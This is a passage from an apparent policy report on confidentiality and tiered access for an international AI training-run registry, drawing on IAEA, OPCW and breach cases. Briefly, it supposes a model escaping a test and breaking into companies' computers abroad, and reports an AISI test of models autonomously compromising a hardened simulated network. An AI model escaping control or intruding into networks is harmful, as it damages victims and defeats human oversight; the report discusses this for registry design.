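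Article 5 of the standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Iran quoted its version of the article in a 2021 letter that the IAEA published. The agency may not give information it obtains under the agreement to any state, organisation or person. However, it may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff whose duties require it, but only as much as the agency's work makes necessary. The Board can publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

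Under paragraph 2(b), the OPCW instead presumes that member states need each other's declarations. If an AI registry followed Article 5 instead, China would not automatically receive an American developer's filing, only what the secretariat chose to report to a governing board.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, the agreement that widens inspectors' access, requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, staff employment terms, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report to its Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Article 5 still binds the IAEA because it is part of the main agreement.

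Governments negotiated the wider access and the confidentiality rules together. The committee that drafted the protocol assumed that the Board would adopt confidentiality rules before the protocol or alongside it. In March 1997 the Board endorsed such rules, set out in GOV/2897, and asked the secretariat to add detail with the help of government experts. The experts met that November, and the Board later adopted their supplement, GOV/2959. AI developers and their governments could reasonably ask that a registry's confidentiality rules likewise be settled before the first filing is due.

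Under the 1997 regime, a state can ask the agency to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency cannot declassify it without that state's consent. The staff regulations forbid employees to use what they learn for private advantage, even after they leave. Departing employees must also confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

### Why reports to the Board are so detailed

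The exception for the Board is large because its members are 35 governments, including the United States, China and Russia. Board members need enough evidence to decide whether a country has broken its agreement. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the agency's founding statute also provides for reporting violations to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. A government can therefore keep much less secret once others suspect it of cheating.

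In Iran's case, much less is kept from other member states. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) went to the Board and the Security Council in September 2025. It put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. It also gave the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and described Iran's plan to install a newer type at its underground plant at Fordow. The equivalents for an AI developer would be its compute, its chip count and its next hardware upgrade.

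Iran argued in 2021 that such detail goes far beyond what it had agreed to. It cited arrangements under which the agency may publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of material in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If we take each part of the 2025 stock held as uranium hexafluoride gas, the form that centrifuges use, at its maximum enrichment, the total is:

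440.9 × 0.60² + 184.1 × 0.20² + 6,024.4 × 0.05² + 2,391.1 × 0.02² ≈ 182 effective kilograms

About 73 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, close to the level in ordinary reactor fuel, would give the same total. Reporting only the combined figure would protect Iran's secrets. But the Board most needed to know whether the stock included material a short step from weapons grade, and it could not tell that from the total.

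An AI dispute would create the same difficulty. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the developer in the hypothetical run declares 9 × 10^25 instead of the true 3.1 × 10^26. To show that the declaration is implausible, the secretariat would have to disclose the chip count and dates, which, combined with the declared figure, imply a suspiciously low utilisation rate of about 12%.

The developer's home state could answer that xAI reportedly achieved only 11% efficiency. The secretariat would then need stronger evidence, such as power records or the developer's own 40% efficiency in earlier runs. By the end of the argument, every government on the board would know the developer's chip count, dates and efficiency, even if the developer had told the truth.

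### How Board reports reach the press

As early as September 2005, Iran complained in a letter published as INFCIRC/657 that Western media always released the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on Iranian nuclear facilities, which were attacked almost twenty years later.

Recent reports support the complaint about the media. The Board released the two reports dated 3 September 2025 on 11 September, three days after the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) appeared. The next quarterly report, again called *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), was dated 12 November and marked "for official use only". Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue',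 IAEA report says* (2025) described it that same day, eight days before the Board released it.

Neither case shows who passed the report on. In *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (November 2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Iran's foreign ministry blames American and European pressure and calls the leaks intentional. The early disclosures are documented, but this explanation for them comes from Iran.

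Most of the specific complaints in Iran's 2021 letter, INFCIRC/954, concern the way reports travel:

- **The website.** The agency distributes reports through a site called GovAtom. Iran counted more than 1,000 users from all member states, including people who had left their diplomatic missions but still had active accounts.
- **The Security Council.** Iran said that the council released reports on the 2015 nuclear deal before the Board had decided to do so.
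- **Technical briefings.** Iran objected to unnecessary detail in the secretariat's informal meetings with governments.
- **Former staff.** Iran demanded an investigation of Olli Heinonen, once the agency's head of safeguards, but the letter does not identify any information that he disclosed.

The letter also leaves out which official leaked which report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* gives a clearer example of what Iran objected to. Reuters had reported from a confidential document that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a press report revealing plans for its next computing cluster.

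If Iran's count of GovAtom users was right, the agency's reports had more than seven times as many potential readers as the OPCW's exchange system had active users in April 2026. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Assume that each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report. With 1,000 readers, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

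If only the 35 Board governments received the report, with three readers each, the chance of a leak would fall to about 10%. Over four quarterly reports, it would still be about 34%. The true risk probably depends less on the number of readers than these figures suggest, because a government that wants to influence a debate may leak on purpose, and it needs only one copy.

Iran proposed restricting the reports to Board members, marking them "confidential" and publishing them only with its consent. It also suggested a commission, modelled on the OPCW's, to settle disputes about confidentiality. Limiting who can read reports and keeping them confidential would be sensible for any registry. The consent rule has some basis in the wording of Article 5, but it would let a government under suspicion block publication of the evidence against it.

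Iran also wanted the agency to stop including detailed results in its reports, but other governments would be unlikely to accept that. In November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Britain's ambassador told the Board that Iran had to provide "precise information" on its nuclear material and facilities. Detailed reports do not guarantee agreement, however. Russia and China receive the same reports as everyone else, but they have opposed all recent Board resolutions against Iran, as Asharq Al-Awsat notes.

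### What Iran has alleged since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's accusations about leaks became much more serious that month because they now concerned a country at war with Iran.

Iranian sources told the news agency Fars that someone had secretly given Israel Iran's classified letters to the IAEA, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. In July, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that the adviser also accused inspectors of spying.

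That November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more specific claim. He said the first site Israel struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*. A year later he told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi was giving sensitive information to Iran's adversaries, according to Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries*.

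Eslami was more cautious in the formal letters he wrote during the bombing. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces four of them, dated 13 to 22 June. In them, he accuses Grossi of inaction and complicity for not condemning the attacks, but not of leaking anything.

### What the agency answered

Grossi rejected the accusation during the Board's meeting in November 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that he called claims that his agency had helped Israel "lies". He said that the attacked sites, and much of what happened inside them, were well known to the public.

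The agency had made its own accusation before the war, in a confidential report of 31 May 2025. It said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that Grossi said this had happened several years earlier. An AI registry would face the same threat from the governments it monitors, because a home state that could read the secretariat's analysis would learn which of its filings had aroused suspicion.

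### What is established

In one lapse that both Iran and the IAEA acknowledge, two inspectors at Fordow kept some pages of a design questionnaire on 14 May 2025 and took them to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the plant. The agency returned the pages, which partly described the plant's interior, on 26 May and expressed regret. It maintains that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality occurred. Iran called the removal a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the inspectors.

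The United States bombed Fordow less than a month after the pages went back. That timing may explain why the incident alarmed Iran, but nothing on the public record connects the pages to the attack.

The documents that Iranian media published in June 2025 do not prove the larger accusation. They include an Israeli request to meet Grossi, made when he chaired a group of nuclear exporting countries, and emails with someone an Iranian outlet called an IAEA representative. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in them. A sceptical reader may want a more neutral source, since JNS took its article from an Israeli newspaper, but a meeting request would be weak evidence whoever assessed it.

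Eslami's claim about the fuel plate plant is harder to test. The agency's reports list the plant among the facilities Israel hit, but they came out after the attack and do not show who knew its location beforehand. Israel had other sources, including Iran's nuclear archive, which its intelligence service seized in 2018. That material later supplied much of what the IAEA knows about the programme, according to The Jerusalem Post.

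Israel might not have needed a secret source inside the IAEA to get the agency's reports. It is a member state and has had an ambassador there. If GovAtom was open to users from every member state, as Iran says, Israeli officials could have read detailed reports on Iran by logging in. The public evidence therefore shows that Article 5 leaves a legitimate route for sensitive facts to reach a hostile government, but not that the IAEA secretly helped Israel.

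The Director General can also disclose facts in public remarks. In March 2026, Grossi said that a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not yet visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna warned that unauthorised disclosure of such information could breach the agency's obligations, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*.

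Iran's main stated reason for keeping inspectors out is the threat of attack, rather than confidentiality. In February 2026, it said that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations" while threats of attack continued, the IAEA (2026) told its Board. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* reports that Iran repeated this argument in November. Iran also raised concerns about protecting its information after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

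A reward of that size would tempt some people with access to a registry, and a rival AI company could afford to pay more. Even an unproven allegation can do damage, because a government that already wants to stop reporting can cite it and the secretariat cannot easily disprove it.

### Choosing between the two models

| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | Other member states need the declarations | Other states may not have the information |
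| What other governments receive | Declarations, apparently with commercial details removed | Agreed summaries, and detailed reports when a programme is in dispute |
| Who checks a declaration | The secretariat and other governments | Mainly the secretariat |
| Main benefit | Mutual assurance | Secrecy for the state that files |
| Main weakness | Rivals receive declarations routinely | Governments must trust the secretariat, and secrecy weakens in a dispute |

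The value of mutual checking depends on how much other governments could add. Suppose the secretariat has a 70% chance of noticing a false filing, and a rival government reading the same filing has an independent 50% chance. Sharing it would raise the chance that at least one of them notices to:

1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same evidence, but every filing, including the honest ones, would lose its secrecy. A rival government could also help without reading any filings, by sending its own intelligence to the secretariat and asking whether it matches them.

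Which model suits an AI registry depends on what governments want from it:

| Purpose | Better model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing who trains large models | OPCW | Names and broad ranges are enough, and cause little harm if they leak |
| Warning of dangerous capabilities | OPCW | Each government needs the warning to protect its own country |
| Checking runs against a compute limit | IAEA | The check needs exact compute, chip counts and dates |
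| Receiving notice of planned runs | IAEA | The dates are most valuable to rivals before release |
| Proving a violation | Neither is sufficient | The governments that judge the case need details that both models try to protect |

A treaty like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, in which American and Chinese inspectors would approve each training run, combines the purposes in a way neither model handles well. The two governments with the most to gain from a filing would see it before the run began. The IAEA approach could keep filings from them only if both agreed to let the secretariat approve runs alone, and neither seems close to trusting an international body that much.

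For a registry that enforces a compute limit, Article 5 is still the better starting point, because sharing exact filings by default would expose every law-abiding developer to catch a few violators. Its weakness is that it lets the Board receive information "to the extent necessary", and Iran and the agency have argued for years about how much is necessary. An AI treaty should list in advance the facts that the secretariat may give its governing board when it suspects a violation, since the accused government and its accusers are unlikely to agree on a list once a dispute has begun.

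## Deciding who may read which part of an AI filing

An AI registry can apply different rules to different fields in a filing. It could follow the chemical weapons practice for fields that other governments need, and the nuclear practice for fields that would mainly help a rival. Under this approach, usually called tiered access, the rules set who may read each field, in how much detail and when.

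Financial regulators have already had to decide who may read which parts of a shared database. Trade repositories hold central electronic records of derivatives contracts that banks and other firms negotiate privately, and authorities in many countries want to read those records. CPSS, an international body of central banks, and IOSCO, an international body of securities regulators, published guidance on this in *Authorities' access to trade repository data* (2013). An earlier draft matched each authority's function to the minimum access it would typically require, according to FindKnowDo's *CPSS and IOSCO Publish Consultative Report on Global Authorities’ Access*.

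ISDA (2012), the derivatives trade association, still objected that the draft would let authorities with many different mandates see individual transactions and the names of the parties. An authority can usually describe its function broadly enough to justify seeing almost everything. A stricter test is whether a fact could change a specific decision the reader has to make.

### What each reader has to decide

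The registry's checking staff decide whether a filing is accurate and whether the run stayed within the treaty's limits. They do this by comparing the run's exact compute, chip count and dates, so they need all three together. But only the few people assigned to a run need its figures. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a similar practice at METR, a non-profit that tests unreleased models. Only researchers directly involved in a test may know which developer's model it concerns, and even they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

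The home state decides whether to enforce its own laws and whether the data centre needs protection from spies or saboteurs. If it receives filings first, it already has the original filing. When a developer trains abroad, the host government needs the site, the dates and the number of chips, while the developer's own government mainly needs the total compute. Neither should see the working notes of the staff who check filings, because the notes would show a cheating government what the staff suspect.

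To decide whether to stay in the agreement and keep to its limits, other member states need to know who trained a model, in which country, roughly how large the training run was and whether it was lawful. They don't need these details before the developer releases the model. Until then, the secretariat could tell them each quarter only whether any run has broken a limit. Some developers may never release a model, so the secretariat should send member states the details no later than a year after training ends.

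A governing council decides whether to order an investigation or penalise a violation. It normally needs no more information than other member states do, but it needs evidence when a violation is suspected. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It could invite other governments to its debates and give them "relevant sensitive information", so more governments might see it with each dispute. Any list of facts that the secretariat may disclose to the council should therefore also apply to any invited governments.

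Outside researchers judge whether the thresholds and checks are working. Old filings with the names removed would often be enough for this, but readers could still guess who was behind the largest runs. Researchers could instead send their calculations to the secretariat, whose staff would run them on the records and release only the results. The treaty should provide for researchers' access so that it does not depend on the home state's goodwill. CNA reports that in October 2026 the US government lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. A government could obstruct researchers' access to filings in the same way.

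Members of the public decide whether to use a product and whether to support the agreement. For the first decision, they need to know only that the developer has registered the model.

### Two proposals for sharing AI disclosures

Belfield starts from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to give trusted actors, including their home governments, the information they could not publish. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before training: dates, compute, training data, expected capabilities, monitoring during the run, the computing cluster, security, and arrangements for testing. He argues that companies already hold all of this information, so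 the extra work would be small.

McKernon and colleagues recommend a registry that starts out almost entirely private. Only approved officials could read it, though anyone could search a public page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that test results could help people misuse a model, and that developers might cut back on safety if they could see how close their rivals were. They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up, because it would raise fewer legal questions and companies would resist it less. The quicker setup is a stronger reason to start with a private registry than to keep it private permanently.

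| Information | Belfield | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates | Weigh public benefit against commercial cost | Not collected |
| Training compute | Weigh public benefit against commercial cost | Officials only |
| Computing cluster | Public, unless this increases risk | General hardware details, for officials only |
| Security | Public statement that it is adequate; details for governments | Officials only |
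| Safety tests | Public plans for who will test and for how long | Results for officials only |

The two proposals agree that governments should see security details that the public should not. They differ mainly on cases where the need for secrecy is unclear. Belfield would require companies to justify withholding a fact, whereas McKernon and colleagues would withhold it until someone made a case for release. Their registry would keep more secret even though developers would file later, after training has ended and its schedule has lost some of its value.

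Belfield also gives a reason not to divide filings too finely. A training run's length, compute, amount of data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, so a reader who has all four can notice when one looks wrong. If the registry gave each fact to a different analyst, nobody could make that comparison.

Neither proposal specifies what a rival government may read. Belfield's trusted actors are mainly home governments, and McKernon and colleagues leave international sharing to later agreements. An international registry needs a rule for this, because its members would include the governments that developers worry about most.

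### The hypothetical run, field by field

The EU's Code of Practice already includes a form with crosses beside each item to show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. The companies receive their items without asking, while the regulators have to request theirs.

The table below does the same for the hypothetical run. It assumes the treaty bans runs above 10^27 FLOP, which makes this one lawful. "Later" means when the developer releases the model or a year after training ends, whichever comes first. The checking staff would read the exact figures at the home state's office, so the registry's database would hold only ranges.

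| Field | Checking staff | Home state | Other member states | Council, in a suspected violation | Outside researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name | Name | Name, later | Name | Nothing | Whether a released model is registered |
| Total compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, later | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Results covering many runs | Yearly total for all developers |
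| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | Nothing | 100,000, if still in dispute | Results covering many runs | Nothing |
| Dates | 1 March to 30 May | 1 March to 30 May | First half of the year, later | Exact dates, if still in dispute | Year | Nothing |
| Site | Address | Address | Country, later | Country | Nothing | Nothing |
| Architecture, code and data | On site, if a check requires it | As national law requires | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
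| Security | Whether it meets the standard | Full details | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whether it meets the standard |
| Safety results | Full results | Full results | Warning of any dangerous capability, at once | Relevant results | Summary, later | Summary, later |
| Finding | Full reasons | Result | Lawful, later | Result and evidence | Result, later | Any confirmed violation |

Safety warnings are the main exception to the delay for other member states, because a government cannot prepare for a danger it learns about a year late. A warning could describe the capability without naming the developer or explaining how to reproduce it.

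The council's access poses the greatest risk to an honest developer. Any government that receives the compute total, chip count and dates together can work out the 40% utilisation rate. The secretariat should therefore first tell the council only that a declared total looks implausible, and should ask the developer to explain it. The council would receive the chip count and dates only if the explanation failed.

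Refusals can also reveal secrets. METR warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener can learn something by elimination. If a registry's public page showed "confidential" for an unreleased model and "not found" for an invented one, a competitor could type in likely names until one came up as "confidential". The page should return "no released model found" in both cases.

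### Why a published total can reveal one developer's figure

A yearly total for all developers can reveal one developer's figure to another, because anyone who contributed to the total can subtract their own. Suppose only two developers file in a year and the registry publishes a total of 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that used 5.0 × 10^26 would learn that its rival used exactly 3.1 × 10^26.

Adding a third developer to the total gives only limited protection. If the third developer used 1.9 × 10^26, the total rises to 10.0 × 10^26, and the largest developer learns that the other two used 5.0 × 10^26 between them. If the largest developer can estimate from outside evidence that the smallest used between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^26, it can place the hypothetical run between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^26. Two developers that pooled their figures could work out the remaining developer's figure exactly.

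Even a total covering five developers may reveal too much if three of them are small. Suppose the five used 5.0, 3.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of 8.7 × 10^26. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 3.1 × 10^26 and learn that the largest used at most 5.6 × 10^26, only 12% above the true figure.

Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish business surveys. A common solution is to check how much of a total remains after removing the two largest contributors. An AI registry could publish an exact total only if it meets three conditions:

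1. At least five developers with separate owners contributed.
2. All the developers except the two largest together used at least half as much compute as the largest.
3. At least three home states contributed, and all except the two largest together account for at least half as much as the largest.

Under the second condition, the second-largest developer's estimate of a rival's compute would be at least 50% too high. Outsiders can often already estimate that compute within a factor of two, so the developer would learn little from the total.

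The third condition is necessary because a government may hold the filings of several developers. Suppose five developers used 5.0, 3.1, 1.9, 0.6 and 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a total of 11.0 × 10^26. The last three add up to 2.9, or 58% of the largest, so the total meets the second condition. But if the developers that used 3.1 and 0.6 are Chinese and the others American, the US government can subtract the American developers' 7.3 from 11.0 and learn that China's developers used 3.7 × 10^26.

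Because frontier training is concentrated in two countries, the total would probably fail the third condition in most years. In those years, the registry could publish only a range, such as 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and release the exact total several years later, when it would be of little use to a competitor. Chip totals would need a longer delay because they stay useful for longer.

The registry should publish each total once and not revise it. If a late filing raised the total from 11.0 to 14.1 × 10^26, the difference would reveal the size of the newly reported run. Even careful rules may leave researchers with too little data. CPSS raised this problem in its consultation on trade repositories, when it asked whether they could keep data anonymous without unduly restricting what authorities received.

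### Opening a record and keeping track of readers

The table's limits would offer little protection if one analyst could open any record alone. Two people should approve each opening, and the second should come from an office that does no checking. If each approver mistakenly allows one improper request in 20, and they judge independently, both will allow only one in 400. Two colleagues on the same team would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. To limit the paperwork, one approval could cover a named analyst and a named run for 30 days.

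The developer and its home state should be able to see a log of when someone opened a filing and for what purpose. This would help them notice improper access, but it could also warn a cheat that the staff were suspicious. The staff could weaken that warning by also opening filings at random. Suppose 5 of 100 filings look suspicious, and the staff open those 5 and a random 24 of the others. A developer that sees its filing was opened can then infer only about a 17% chance (5 in 29) that the staff suspect it. The log could give each reader's job but not their name, which would make it harder for a government to pressure individual analysts.

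Secrecy should also end on a set date, except for training code and security arrangements. When a field's date arrives, the field could go to other member states first and to the public later. The order in which fields are released matters, because if the total and dates became public after two years and the chip count after five, nobody could calculate the utilisation rate from the registry's data until the fifth year. The 400 scientists who proposed an incident registry in October 2026 likewise said that its records should eventually become public, according to CNA.

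### Emergency access

The normal process for approving access may be too slow once a model is causing harm. Suppose a model escapes from a test and begins breaking into companies' computers abroad. The affected governments would need the developer's emergency contact, the model's known capabilities, signs of its activity, and whether copies are still running, but not the number of chips used to train it or the training code.

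The treaty could define this short list in advance and let the head of the secretariat, with one other official's approval, send it to the affected governments immediately. The developer and the home state would receive notice the same day. A government that wanted more information would have to state which decision depended on it and who would read it.

Scher and colleagues would give the head of their treaty's technical body a comparable power over compute limits. The head could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A time limit works less well for disclosures, because a disclosure cannot be undone once a government has read it. Limiting what the emergency list contains and having the council review every use are more important.

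Governments may soon gain some experience with this kind of exchange. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They could use the pilot to test an emergency list without waiting for a registry of training runs.

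### Whether rivals would trust findings they cannot check

A Chinese official who receives a finding that an American training run was lawful has to trust the people who wrote it. If the official doesn't, tiered access protects the developer but fails to give China the reassurance the agreement was meant to provide.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, argues for far greater openness. She discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Under Plan A, everyone could see almost anything that a company's AI researchers could see, including training code, but model weights and customer data would stay protected. Researchers at competing companies have the expertise and the incentive to find violations, and they could point them out as they happened.

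Cotra also describes how secrecy limited METR, where she works, during its assessment of risks at AI companies. METR had to justify its questions in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a very small group within METR could see and discuss all the answers. A wider group raised many new considerations once it could discuss them. A strict need-to-know rule at a registry could similarly exclude the person who would have noticed a problem.

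Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside audits. The registry would therefore need ways to make its findings believable without opening the filings to everyone.

Joint teams of an American, a Chinese and a third-country analyst could check every filing from the United States or China and report only whether they agreed with the finding. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid American and Chinese inspectors to take data or storage devices from the site, but an inspector could still remember three numbers and calculate the utilisation rate later.

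Software that all three governments had examined could instead compare the figures and show the team only whether they were consistent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes fixed compliance tests of this kind, and notes that letting people run follow-up tests would make confidentiality harder to protect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes hardware that would also let a developer prove selected facts about a training run to chosen readers. Until such hardware is ready, someone still has to confirm that the figures entered into the software are true.

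Member states should also have the right to challenge a finding. A government with contrary evidence, such as satellite images of an undeclared data centre, could require a second team to repeat the check. The government would receive the new finding but not the filing. A limit of perhaps three challenges a year would discourage governments from using them to collect information.

The accused government must not be able to block a challenge inspection. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council approves these inspections and appears to need consensus to do so, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it.

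Governments could also test the checking staff directly. Suppose they jointly plant 20 false filings among the real ones and the staff detect 14. The observed detection rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. A rival could use that estimate to decide how far to trust the staff without seeing any real filings.

These measures suit a compute limit, where everyone knows in advance which facts matter. They would work less well for rules against dangerous training methods, because assessors may not know what to ask until they have seen how a developer works. To enforce such rules, the registry would have to let a larger group of assessors explore freely at the developer's site and accept a greater risk that one of them would leak what they saw.

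## Securing a registry that firms report to directly

If developers file directly with the registry, its database contains the full filings of competing companies from rival states, and no national authority has removed anything from them first. For the hypothetical run, the secretariat would receive the exact compute, the number of chips (100,000), the dates and the site's address. It would also receive the same details from the developer's competitors about their own runs.

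Direct filing also means that no government chooses a filing's classification level. The registry would have to either set the level itself or leave the choice to developers, who would tend to pick the highest.

### One store or several

Suppose five developers' filings sit in five separate stores, and each store has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of losing at least one developer's filings is:

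1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.02^5, or about one in 312 million. If one store holds everything and has the same chance of a breach, the chance of losing all the filings at once is 2% a year.

On average, both arrangements lose 2% of the filings a year, but separate stores have small losses more often. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is about 64% with five stores and 18% with one. A thief who takes all five developers' filings can compare their efficiency, chip numbers and schedules, so the full set is worth far more than five times a single filing. This favors separate stores, unless governments would abandon the registry after any leak, in which case the single store is better.

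Stores are independent if a breach of one does not make a breach of the others more likely. In practice they often aren't, because separate stores may use the same software, employ the same contractors or be of interest to the same spy agency. In January 2024, hackers used flaws in one brand of remote-access equipment to compromise two separate systems at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

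Suppose instead that half of each store's risk in the example comes from a flaw shared by all five, so there is a 1% chance of a breach that exposes every store and a 1% chance of a separate breach at each. The chance of losing at least one store falls to 5.9%, but the chance of losing all five rises from one in 312 million to about one in 100.

The example also assumes that all the stores are equally secure. Five small national offices might each have a 5% chance of a breach each year, because they can't afford the specialists that one large organisation can. Together they would lose an average of 5% of the filings a year, against 2% for the central store. But a central store would attract more determined attackers.

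A registry that receives filings directly can still divide them, for example by keeping each developer's filings in a separate vault with different software and administrators. It could also store compute totals, chip counts and dates separately, so that a thief would need to break into three vaults to calculate a developer's utilisation. The weak point would be the computer where analysts combine the three figures.

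### Attacks on comparable files

The OPCW came close to a breach in 2018. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018), Russian agents parked a car full of electronic equipment at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague and tried to hack into its computers. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* identifies them as a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, with British help, and the Netherlands expelled four agents.

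The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) reports that the secretariat found no evidence that the operation had compromised any information. The secretariat also knew of other attempts to get into its systems with malicious software. Russia was a member of the OPCW at the time, so a government with the right to see some of an organisation's information may still try to steal the rest.

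The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a closer match for direct filing, because it evaluates medicines for the EU and companies send it detailed commercial files to win approval. In December 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that intruders had accessed documents from their COVID-19 vaccine application on an EMA server, as Security Affairs' *EMA* reports.

EMA found that the breach was limited to one computer application, which suggests that separating systems can contain the damage. But the attackers took material from that application, and EMA later confirmed that some companies' documents had appeared on the internet.

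The attackers also published internal emails about the vaccine evaluations. EMA found that the individual emails were authentic, but the attackers had combined selected messages from different people and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

Someone who stole AI filings could alter them before leaking them, for instance by putting a real chip count beside a false date so that a lawful training run appeared to break a limit. The developer could disprove this by publishing the correct filing, but that would reveal more of its secrets. It would be better for an independent auditor to compare the leaked version with the original and announce only whether they match.

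The third case, described in CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, is an intrusion between 23 and 26 January 2024 into a system that held security plans for chemical plants. The intruder installed a hidden program on a remote-access device made by Ivanti and used the program several times over two days. The system contained surveys of the chemicals at each site, assessments of the site's vulnerabilities, and descriptions of its fences, locks and alarms.

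CISA's investigation found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or gone beyond the device. But according to a fuller notice to Congress, attached to a letter from US Senator Grassley (2025), CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence" because the system was old and gave investigators little visibility.

The data were encrypted, but CISA found copies of the encryption keys in the same system. It said the design would have hidden the keys from the intruder. A registry should not rely on hiding its keys this way if it can store them elsewhere.

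Two other details in the documents published by Grassley would concern a registry's designers. CISA, which defends federal networks, had ordered other agencies to deal with the Ivanti flaws on 19 January, and says that it quickly complied itself. Yet it learned of the compromise from a security researcher and a vendor on 25 and 26 January, rather than detecting it itself.

The system also held personal data on 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to dangerous parts of chemical plants. Some records dated from 2015, and the vetting had ended in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. A registry could avoid part of this risk by deleting exact dates and chip counts once it has checked them and the dispute period has passed.

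### What AI attackers could do by December 2026

All three cases predate the AI systems available to attackers in late 2026. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of whether AI models could break into a well-defended network without human help. The two models it names are OpenAI's.

The simulated network, Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company with commercially sensitive research, so its secrets resembled a registry's. The designers planted no route into it. They separated its corporate, management and research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to obtain what it needed to take control of the research systems.

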